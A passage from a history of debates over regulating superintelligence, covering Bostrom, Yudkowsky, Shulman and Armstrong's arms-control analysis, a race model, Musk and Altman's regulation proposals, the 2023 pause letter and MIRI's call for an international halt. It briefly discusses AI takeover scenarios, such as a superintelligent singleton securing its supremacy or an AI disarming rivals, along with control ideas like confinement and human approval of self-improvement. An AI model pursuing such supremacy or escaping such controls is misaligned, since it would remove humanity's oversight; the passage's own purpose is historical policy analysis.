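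Bostrom's examples of what states might have to stop, though, came mainly from nanotechnology and weapons. For AI he relied more on a principle from the same paper, differential technological development, under which dangerous technologies are slowed and those that protect against them are sped up. He counted superintelligence partly as a protective technology. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he reasoned that people would probably have to take the risk of superintelligence eventually. If it came first and went well, it could remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

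To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 30% risk. If superintelligence comes first and then prevents a nanotechnological disaster, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%. But this calculation assumes that the extra time does not make superintelligence safer. If the delay cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the total risk would be 28%, slightly lower than if superintelligence came first. The two orders are equally risky if the delay cuts the risk from superintelligence to 12.5%.

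Anyone who accepted Bostrom's conclusion had a reason to ask governments to restrain nanotechnology and leave AI alone, even if they did not dislike the state or believe that laws fail.

Bostrom also wrote about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he specified that this agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a set of shared moral rules that enforced themselves. He thought it could end arms races and keep dangerous inventions in check, but that a bad one could be a permanent disaster.

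Another of his examples was a superintelligent machine. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky with the Sysop, treated superintelligence as something that might one day do a government's work. The paper analyzed a concept, so its lack of an AI policy proves little by itself. But Bostrom had several occasions between 2002 and 2006 to apply his case for international action to AI projects, and his advice on AI was still mostly about how careful its builders should be and the order in which technologies should arrive.

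### Why Kurzweil treated AI differently

Kurzweil gave explicit reasons for treating the technologies differently, though his support for regulation was never wholehearted. He told the House committee that existing rules were enough for the nanotechnology of the time, and complained that drug regulation slowed scientists working on defences against engineered diseases, while a bioterrorist needed no approval. But he accepted that some things should be regulated, such as publishing the genomes of the most dangerous pathogens or modifying the common cold to make it deadly.

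Kurzweil could describe a technical safeguard for nanotechnology that officials might require. In the "broadcast architecture", a machine cannot copy itself until it receives instructions from a secure central computer. It does not pass the instructions on to its copies, and its memory is too small to hold all of them. Kurzweil pointed out that a determined opponent could give the machine a bigger memory. He concluded that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders must stay a step ahead.

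In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that no purely technical strategy could protect people from AI, because defenders cannot stay ahead of an opponent who is permanently smarter than they are. He believed that an open market, in which people accept or reject each small improvement, was the best way to give machines human values, and that secretive government programmes would only make the situation less stable.

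He had other reasons. He expected people to merge with their machines, so the new intelligence would still be human and there would be no separate species to guard against. He also admired the software industry. He told the committee that the industry had kept computer viruses to a nuisance with almost no regulation and no licensing of programmers, and that it might have contributed more to economic progress than any other enterprise in history.

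Kurzweil's main argument applies to a superintelligence that already exists. A regulator who acts earlier has to outwit only the company that wants to build one, and governments routinely inspect companies. His comparison with computer viruses is weak because, as Winner said at the hearing, a computer virus stays inside computers, while the other technologies could enter the body and the natural world. Computer viruses are also a nuisance, which leaves time to learn from mistakes. Kurzweil's argument that people will merge with machines is better, because someone who believed it would have seen a law against superintelligence as a law against improving people. But it depends on the merger happening before independent machines surpass people.

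### What the comparisons rule out

Libertarian politics cannot explain why Peterson, Bostrom and Kurzweil made different recommendations for nanotechnology and superintelligence, since all three were willing to involve governments in nanotechnology, and Bostrom was willing to override national sovereignty. Politics remains a plausible influence on More and his audience, because his conclusions hardly changed between the two technologies.

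Lack of means is not a much better explanation. The Foresight Institute was a small nonprofit whose ideas many scientists considered science fiction, yet its president, Peterson, testified before Congress. Colvin estimated that the government was about to spend nearly a billion dollars on nanotechnology that year, so legislators already had a bill on it to amend, but none on AI. The government's interest in nanotechnology therefore helps explain why Peterson had a plan ready and a hearing at which to present it, but not why nobody responded to Sherman's question about AI with a proposal.

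The claim that bans fail also does not set AI apart from nanotechnology, because Drexler, Peterson and Kurzweil made it about nanotechnology too, and it led them to look for alternatives to a ban. The expectation of sudden change did not deter them either. Peterson warned that once nanotechnology reached certain points, "very rapid change can take place", and she gave this as a reason to prepare. Expecting a fast takeoff could have led people who thought about AI to prepare too.

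Two beliefs could explain the difference between the discussions of nanotechnology and superintelligence. The first is that nobody could write a useful safety rule for a mind. The Foresight Guidelines describe physical features that an engineer can examine, while Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, for different reasons, doubted that any rule could keep a superintelligence safe. The second is that a good superintelligence would protect people from other dangers. Nobody expected an assembler to decide what was best for humanity, so someone had to govern assemblers, and states were the obvious candidates. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped that a well-designed AI would take over that job.

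There is better evidence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky held the second belief than that Peterson did. Her institute existed to work on nanotechnology, and she may have left AI to others. The first belief was less well founded than it seemed. Peterson's best argument for acting early was that a large project is easy to see, and people can see one without a theory of what it is building. Hibbard used the same idea a month after the hearing, when he proposed finding AI projects by looking for their computers.

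## How policy entered the discussion, 2008 to 2021

After 2008, people who wrote about superintelligence slowly began to study government action instead of dismissing it. They asked what a treaty would have to verify, how a race between projects would affect safety, and who could pay for research, but for several years hardly any of them recommended a law. Two businessmen who had read this work made the first prominent requests for regulation in 2014 and 2015.

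### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter on AI in Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early sign of the change, sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people would have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place.

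He thought that unanimous strategies were unworkable and that giving up a technology usually required one. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeeded, but they took decades, and he advised people not to start one unless they were willing to spend their whole lives on it. He wrote that raising $100 million was hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide.

The strategies that could work depended on the technology. Laws would be useful if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe alone and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from an unfriendly minority. Yudkowsky, who in 2003 had challenged Hibbard to name one useful regulation, now suggested two: legislators could make researchers publish their plans for Friendliness, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. These laws would not prevent every mistake, but they might ensure that most AIs were safe.

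He did not recommend either, because he thought a sharp jump in intelligence was more likely than gradual growth. In that case, the outcome would depend on the first AI to reach some threshold, so one group had to get Friendliness right before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. If no jump came, people could switch to the majoritarian strategy later, and the technical work would still be useful.

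However, a majoritarian strategy takes decades by his own account, so anyone who waited to see whether AI jumped would probably start too late.

His three categories also leave out rules that bind only the few who could build a dangerous machine. If building one takes a huge computer, binding a handful of governments and companies may be enough, without persuading every programmer. An essay by the research group AI Impacts (2016) was more flexible. It used the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, in which some goods depend on the single best effort, others on the weakest link and others on everyone's combined effort. It noted that different parts of developing Friendly AI might fall into different categories.

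A draft of the chapter by Yudkowsky (2006) is dated 31 August 2006, well before publication and less than three months after his last recorded argument with Hibbard.

### Shulman on arms control

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made government action a subject of study. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described a standing disagreement over regulation. Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down and allow more time for safety. Believers in the Singularity replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, and sometimes cited the failures of nuclear control. Shulman examined how far the nuclear comparison held.

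He developed the argument with Stuart Armstrong, who soon worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) identified three differences between a race to build AI and the race to build the bomb. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a lead of several years did not let any of them disarm the rest. But if an AI could greatly speed up research, a lead of a few months might put its owner many generations of technology ahead, and perhaps let that owner disarm even a nuclear-armed rival.

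Developing AI could also be dangerous in itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. History therefore gives little evidence about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk of destroying everyone. With AI, the state that finished first would get most of the benefit, while all states would share the risk of an accident.

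For these reasons states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. But verification would be harder, because an AI project needed only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to watch both throughout every participating country. The threat of punishment might also deter cheating less than it did under a nuclear treaty, because a state that secretly produced a superintelligence could be strong enough to ignore it.

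Vinge and Yudkowsky had used some of the same facts to dismiss bans. Shulman and Armstrong agreed that a complete ban would need strong evidence of high risk in the near future, but they thought states might accept a more limited agreement, with stricter safety measures and a promise to share the benefits. They also suggested that the first powerful AI systems, if they caused no disaster, could help enforce the rules for later ones, although this, like the Sysop, would protect nobody until the first system existed.

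Shulman and Armstrong wrote almost entirely about states. A reader commenting on their abstract online asked whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration.

### Grants instead of rules

The Singularity Institute's own position changed only slightly. In its short statement of aims, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned Bill Joy's call for global restrictions and answered that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". The Institute still mainly promoted Friendly AI, but the statement also listed research that others should take up, including methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid a race that the least careful competitor might win. Staff of the same organisation later drafted a restrictive treaty themselves, *An International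 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues).

The same year, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed in *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) that the federal government pay for research on Friendly AI, without restricting AI research. He was at least as hostile to bans as Max More had been. He argued that people could do AI research in a garage, and that rogue states would have more reason to pursue it if the United States gave it up.

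He argued that a prize would not work, because officials could not define a Friendly AI or even a useful step towards one, and that detailed requirements would fail for the same reason. He preferred grants like those of the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

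This proposal avoids most of the objections in *Creating Friendly AI*. Congress would not have to choose a theory of Friendliness, nobody would have to verify compliance, and other countries could not defeat the policy by ignoring it. Its main defect is that it would fund faster AI as well as safer AI, and would not restrain a careless company that never applied for a grant. But someone who thought all regulation futile could have supported it in 2001, so doubts about regulation cannot explain why the early circle did not ask for public research money.

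McGinnis noted in a footnote that the Institute seemed to favour a hands-off approach by government. A version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* from about 2014 turned this into the stronger claim that the Institute generally aimed to avoid government involvement. The footnote relied on Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise, so neither source is good evidence of what the Institute thought a decade later.

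### Regulation as a promising response

By 2013 the Institute, now called MIRI, was publishing a more favourable assessment of regulation. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. It divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and ways to design an AI to be safe.

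In the version that a physics journal published in December 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy named regulation as one of the five most promising medium-term responses. The others were merging with machines, confining an AI, building an AI that only answers questions, and deliberately designing weaknesses into an AI's motivation. For the long term, they preferred machines that learn human values or think in humanlike ways.

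Sotala and Yampolskiy also stated a requirement that the Institute's original plan had treated lightly. They wrote that a proposal needed a way to make nearly all AIs safe or to stop unsafe ones from doing serious harm. Yudkowsky had relied on the first Friendly AI to deal with the others, but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not assume that one project would win.

### A model of a race

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the argument about races mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

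A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see one another's skill and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It gains from doing so only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader will therefore set *s* to the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1.

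With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the winner's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance doubles to 40%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be perfectly careful. Adding teams raises the risk because it shortens the average lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). Under complete enmity, the average chance of disaster is then about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

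The model also produced an unexpected result, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities, and even about their own. A government that made every project publish its progress, but did nothing else, might therefore encourage teams to take fewer precautions. The numbers illustrate the logic and are not forecasts, since real precautions do not necessarily slow a team down in this simple way. But the danger in the model depended on conditions that a government could change, such as the number of competitors and how much they fear one another's success.

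### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Most of it is about how a superintelligence might arise and why it would be hard to control. In the passages on policy, Bostrom recommends collaboration between projects to reduce the haste of a race and spread the benefits.

According to a summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knew who would gain most. Few people yet considered the project important, so he suggested beginning with endorsements of a "common good principle", under which anyone developing superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He also suggested that companies might promise to share any profits above some enormous sum.

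Both are voluntary commitments that are easy to keep until someone is close to success, when breaking them would be most tempting. In 2002 Bostrom had accepted pre-emptive force against some existential risks, but in his book he did not propose that any government license or inspect AI projects.

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student in science policy, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals assumed AI would be easy to improve once it reached a certain level. A very secretive international project, for example, makes less sense if progress is long and gradual. Goertzel had made a similar point about regulation in 2003.

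### Musk and Altman ask for regulation

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish, but he gave no details.

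Musk was more specific in July 2017, when he spoke to the National Governors Association. He said that governments normally regulate an industry after it has caused harm and the public has protested for years, but that AI was a rare case in which they should act in advance. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what kind of rule he wanted beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk answered that a government should first set up an agency to learn about the technology, then write rules once it understood the situation.

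Ducey's question resembles the challenge Yudkowsky put to Hibbard 14 years earlier, and Musk did not really meet it. But Musk's answer has an advantage over Hibbard's draft law, because an agency that only gathers information cannot force developers to use a bad design. Such an agency can also be ready before a crisis.

Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, made a more detailed proposal in a March 2015 blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 2". He wrote that the United States and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to do this because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust.

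Altman asked for five things. Regulators would look for groups building a superhuman machine, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the law would require safeguards such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and code reviews by outsiders. The first superhuman machine would have to follow built-in rules against harming humanity. Governments would pay for research by groups that complied, especially on safety, and would work out a longer-term plan for living with such machines.

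The third item is the kind of rule that Yudkowsky had expected officials to demand. Altman compared it to one of Asimov's laws and admitted that nobody knew how to implement it. The other items are more practical, because regulators can test a system's abilities and check whether it has a network connection without a theory of machine morality.

Altman answered the old objections briefly. He thought a lone inventor in a garage might succeed first, but that a well-funded group was much more likely to. He expected most large companies and their investors to obey a major law, and he did not think a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. He also expected governments to take over eventually. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes his prediction that once governments were serious they would probably "out-resource any private company".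 It adds exceptions for a takeoff that surprises everyone and for developers who stay hidden or move to a country that protects them.

Both men were sceptical of regulation in general but made an exception for a threat to human survival, so they could ask for this law without changing their politics.

Altman and Musk did not wait for governments, however. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He added that their project would support regulation. They announced OpenAI that December. The two best-known advocates of regulating superintelligence had also adopted the Singularity Institute's old plan, with far more money. Altman's views on regulation changed again after 2022.

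### Puerto Rico, 2015

The largest meeting of the period avoided the subject of restrictions. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, brought AI experts to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend. It published an open letter and a list of research priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Rosy AI Outlook Takes Dark Shift* (2023) describes both documents as mainly upbeat, with some mention of disruptive consequences and a suggestion that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". The article contrasts them with the institute's much darker letter of March 2023.

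The 2015 letter asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Its list of research topics included legal questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, but the letter did not ask governments to pass any laws. Musk signed it less than three months after calling for oversight, and within days he gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

The letter's moderate tone was useful because the organisers wanted the support of leading AI researchers, many of whom considered talk of extinction absurd and feared it would damage their field. Thousands of people signed the letter. A demand for licences would probably have driven many of them away, so the letter is poor evidence that its organisers opposed regulation.

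James Barrat, who wrote a popular book on the dangers of AI, had asked for something stronger the year before. Wikipedia's article quotes his proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, run in partnership with companies, and for a meeting like the one at Asilomar in California in 1975, where biologists agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The conference produced 23 principles, the last of which was close to Bostrom's common good principle, but it did not create an agency.

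### AI governance becomes a field

Much of the new money came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of time and money help others most. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, lists many of its grants, including those to OpenAI and a centre at Berkeley that appear in the table below.

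| Date | Funder | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million |

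Not all of this money paid for policy work, since the Berkeley centre was mainly technical and OpenAI was building AI. But the Georgetown centre was a policy institute in Washington, and its first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. The Georgetown grant was about 1,700 times the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky was trying to raise in 2002.

At Oxford, Bostrom worked with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, first circulated in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) considered what would be special about policy in a world with superintelligence. They grouped their aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. They used the image of a vector field, in which an arrow at each point shows a direction of change, rather than describing an ideal policy. People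 with different politics start from different points, but the prospect of superintelligence should move them all in similar directions, for example towards sharing its benefits more widely. Libertarians and socialists could accept such advice without settling their other disagreements.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published in August 2018, divided the subject into three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do and what it requires); the politics among companies, governments and the public; and what good institutions would look like. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe led, grew out of this work at Oxford and became independent in 2021.

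By 2018, other scholars were teaching students how nuclear history applied to AI, which Shulman had needed to work out for himself. In July of that year, Zwetsloot (2018) compiled a reading list on AI and international security with help from participants in a training course. The list covered bargaining, verification, deterrence and the history of arms control.

Most of this was research rather than advocacy, and governments were slow to accept its premise. In October 2016 the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Officials had become interested in AI by then, but mainly in jobs, bias, self-driving cars and weapons.

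### Conversion or replacement

Yudkowsky, the early circle's most forceful opponent of regulation, still did not support it in 2021. He conceded in 2008 that laws might help in some circumstances, but he continued to favour technical work, and MIRI was still leaving politics to others in 2018.

Bostrom had accepted a large role for governments in principle by 2002, so he did not need to change his mind. Of the 13 people who commented on Vinge in 1998, only he became a leading writer on AI policy in these years. Hibbard and Hughes had called for regulation long before it was respectable, but neither led any of the new centres.

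Most of the policy work came from newcomers. Dafoe and Matheny had careers in political science and government, and Musk and Altman had careers in business. A few people connected the newcomers with those already in the discussion. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, read a draft of Altman's post and then moved to Open Philanthropy, where he later directed grants for AI policy.

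Gleiberman is more critical of this growth, arguing that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" whose leaders kept the transhumanists' goals but changed the justification. She sees an early plan for this in Hughes's 2002 essay, which urged transhumanists to abandon anarcho-capitalism and support government action to make new technologies safe. By emphasising danger, she argues, they protected themselves from the charge of blind optimism and made superintelligence seem inevitable, so that politicians would discuss how to build it safely rather than whether to build it.

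Part of this fits the record badly. Yudkowsky was writing about extinction risk before Hughes's essay appeared, and he rejected regulation both before and after it. The extropians who replied to Hughes mostly resented the essay, and there is little sign that they adopted it as a strategy. MIRI's later proposal for a treaty to halt superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with a campaign to get it built.

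Her argument about what the new field left out is stronger. She quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence, and Soares writing in 2018 that never building it would be comparable to extinction. Researchers in a field whose founders and funders thought this way were likely to study how to manage superintelligence and neglect the case for forbidding it. She also points out that, whatever anyone's motives, OpenAI received $30 million in the name of safety and later started an industry-wide race with ChatGPT.

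A simpler account is that Bostrom and Shulman's arguments persuaded people who already worked on policy, such as Brundage, who was at a science policy centre at Arizona State University. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed Bostrom's book favourably. The journal received the review on 4 September 2014, about two months after the book appeared and four months before Musk's donation, so Brundage took the subject seriously before there was much money in it. The grants probably do explain why so many others could make a career of it.

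The newcomers arrived when AI was visibly improving, after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. Their arrival alone therefore does not show whether policy had been absent because of the early circle's opinions or because of the state of the technology. Shulman's work is more informative, because he began it at the Singularity Institute in 2009, when the Institute was small and AI was still unimpressive. He also expected a takeoff too fast for people to supervise, and he saw that as a reason to study arms control in advance.

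## Calls to regulate or halt, and those who refused, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a member of the community and co-founder of AI Impacts, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) why people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She described a group that had tried for about fifteen years to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and then given up. When others suggested stopping the dangerous machines, the group answered that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. Grace objected that the same people were enthusiastic about tackling huge technical difficulties but resigned to political ones.

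She published the essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but she had been arguing about the subject with friends for months, so the question arose inside the community before the public took much interest in AI.

### Grace's explanations

Grace collected more than fifteen reasons and motives for ignoring the idea. The table compares the closest of these with the five explanations for why government action was absent from earlier discussion.

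| Explanation | Closest reason in Grace's essay | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian politics | Some people disliked seeming to side with Luddites | Rejecting one terrible technology is not opposition to technology |
| An uninterested state and a small community | Convincing professors, let alone the public, seemed absurdly ambitious | Strangers usually understood the danger, and persuading ten company leaders might be enough |
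| The belief that no law could work | Rivals would race ahead, and regulators were ignorant | Racing makes sense only at some levels of risk, and slowing a field takes little understanding |
| A takeoff too fast for politics | Faster progress now might make later progress smoother | This could be true, but nobody had shown it |
| The plan to build a safe machine first | Safety-minded developers ought to win the race | Winning is useless if nobody knows how to make the machine safe |

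Grace did not mention hostility to the state. Her omission is only weak evidence about the 1990s, because many effective altruists with other politics had joined the community since then, and she warned that she saw only a small part of it. But it shows that the idea of slowing AI could go unexamined among people who were not particularly libertarian.

One of the reasons Grace gave could not have applied in 2000. By 2022 many safety researchers had friends at AI companies and thought that campaigning to slow AI would betray those friends and lose their cooperation. Yudkowsky had also worried about alienating the leading laboratories. Grace replied that AI researchers had no moral right to endanger the world, and that many of them also feared AI was dangerous. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%.

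She also suspected, with little confidence, that people in the community had a bad habit of treating any force greater than zero as unlimited. To someone thinking this way, a rule that would miss some dangerous projects seemed worthless, and a temporary delay seemed like no delay. Yudkowsky had reasoned this way in 2001, when he rejected regulation because no law could guarantee a Friendly AI.

Grace used a simple game to answer the fear of rivals. Building a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player who alone has one takes 10 units from the other, so building is always the better choice. If building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own, then on average a player loses 1 unit by building alone, 10 by holding back while the other builds, and 6 if both build. The best choice is then to do whatever the other player does.

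Let *p* be the chance of destruction if anyone builds. With Grace's payoffs, building against a rival who holds back is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is a mistake when *p* is above 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is a mistake only when *p* is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, two players will race unless they trust each other to stop, so a treaty could change the outcome. Grace made up the payoffs and used them only to show that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

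She answered the complaint about ignorant regulators more bluntly, saying that officials need to understand a particular kind of research to speed it up, but can slow a field even if they do their job badly. As an example of a valuable technology held back, she said that American regulators had banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The case is good evidence that governments can stop research that would save lives and make money, though a libertarian could also cite it against regulators.

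### The letter and the TIME article

The argument became public three months later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 letter had asked only for research, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It said they were in an out-of-control race to build minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. Business Insider reported that 1,125 people had signed the call in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

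Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, far more than the six months in the letter.

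He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as training methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the member states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

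Yudkowsky explained in later notes that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He preferred a coalition willing to use force because he thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. In 2001 he had argued that relinquishment fails if a single country refuses it, and he now proposed using force against a country that refused.

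In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could still sign it.

### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until governments were ready for that, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI would support this work by communicating with the public and officials, and technical research would probably be its third priority.

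MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons: its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended such research.

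Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She wrote that MIRI's longer-run advantage was in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She did not expect much success with regulation within three years.

Bourgon's history of MIRI also makes it possible to separate the two reasons in the newsletter. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". If despair about the technical problem had been enough to make people turn to governments, one would expect them to have done so then.

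Yudkowsky continued to dismiss restraint for more than a year. Grace quotes two of his 2022 essays. In one, he wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In the other, he argued that suitable chips were everywhere and that within two years of the first project gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

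The audience changed between those essays and the TIME article. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, said perhaps nobody should build such a machine. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their estimates of the probability of doom. Bourgon had not expected anything like that at the start of the year.

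MIRI therefore seems to have needed both despair about technical research and a receptive public before it turned to government. One commenter defending the new strategy wrote that without the belief that researchers would fail in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The surprise at MIRI also suggests its staff had underestimated politicians. Brad Sherman had been raising superintelligence in Congress since 2000, and almost nobody from the circle had asked him for anything.

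### What Yudkowsky dropped and what he kept

Yudkowsky (2026) made his fullest case for legislation in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in April after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argued that such attacks are wrong and also useless, because other companies and researchers would carry on, and that only a law that applied everywhere could stop them. He proposed that governments gather the expensive chips that AI companies use into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

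He no longer trusted the people leading the field, and his old argument against regulation had depended heavily on that trust. In 2001 he expected the brightest researchers to be the safest and wanted no committee to interfere with them. In 2026 he wrote that company founders and their investors had been "selected to be blind to difficulties".

Yudkowsky had also changed the standard a ban must meet. He once said he would need to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons before he believed anyone could stop AI. He now pointed out that many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could prevent nuclear weapons from spreading to every country. States slowed the spread for decades without one, and he took this partial success as proof that control was possible.

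He kept other premises from 2001 but drew the opposite conclusion from them. He still believed that a single success anywhere would decide everyone's fate, which had led him to think bans futile in 2001 but led him to call for a worldwide ban in 2026. He told supporters of an American moratorium on data centres that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. He also still expected AI to become cheaper to build, which is why his TIME proposal included a ceiling on the computing power used to train AI that would be lowered over time.

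He also kept his doubts about writing safety rules for a mind. In 2003 he had said he could imagine rules simple enough to protect people who did not understand intelligence, but could not write them. A ban on building the machine is a rule of that kind, because officials would have to count chips but would not have to judge whether an AI is benevolent.

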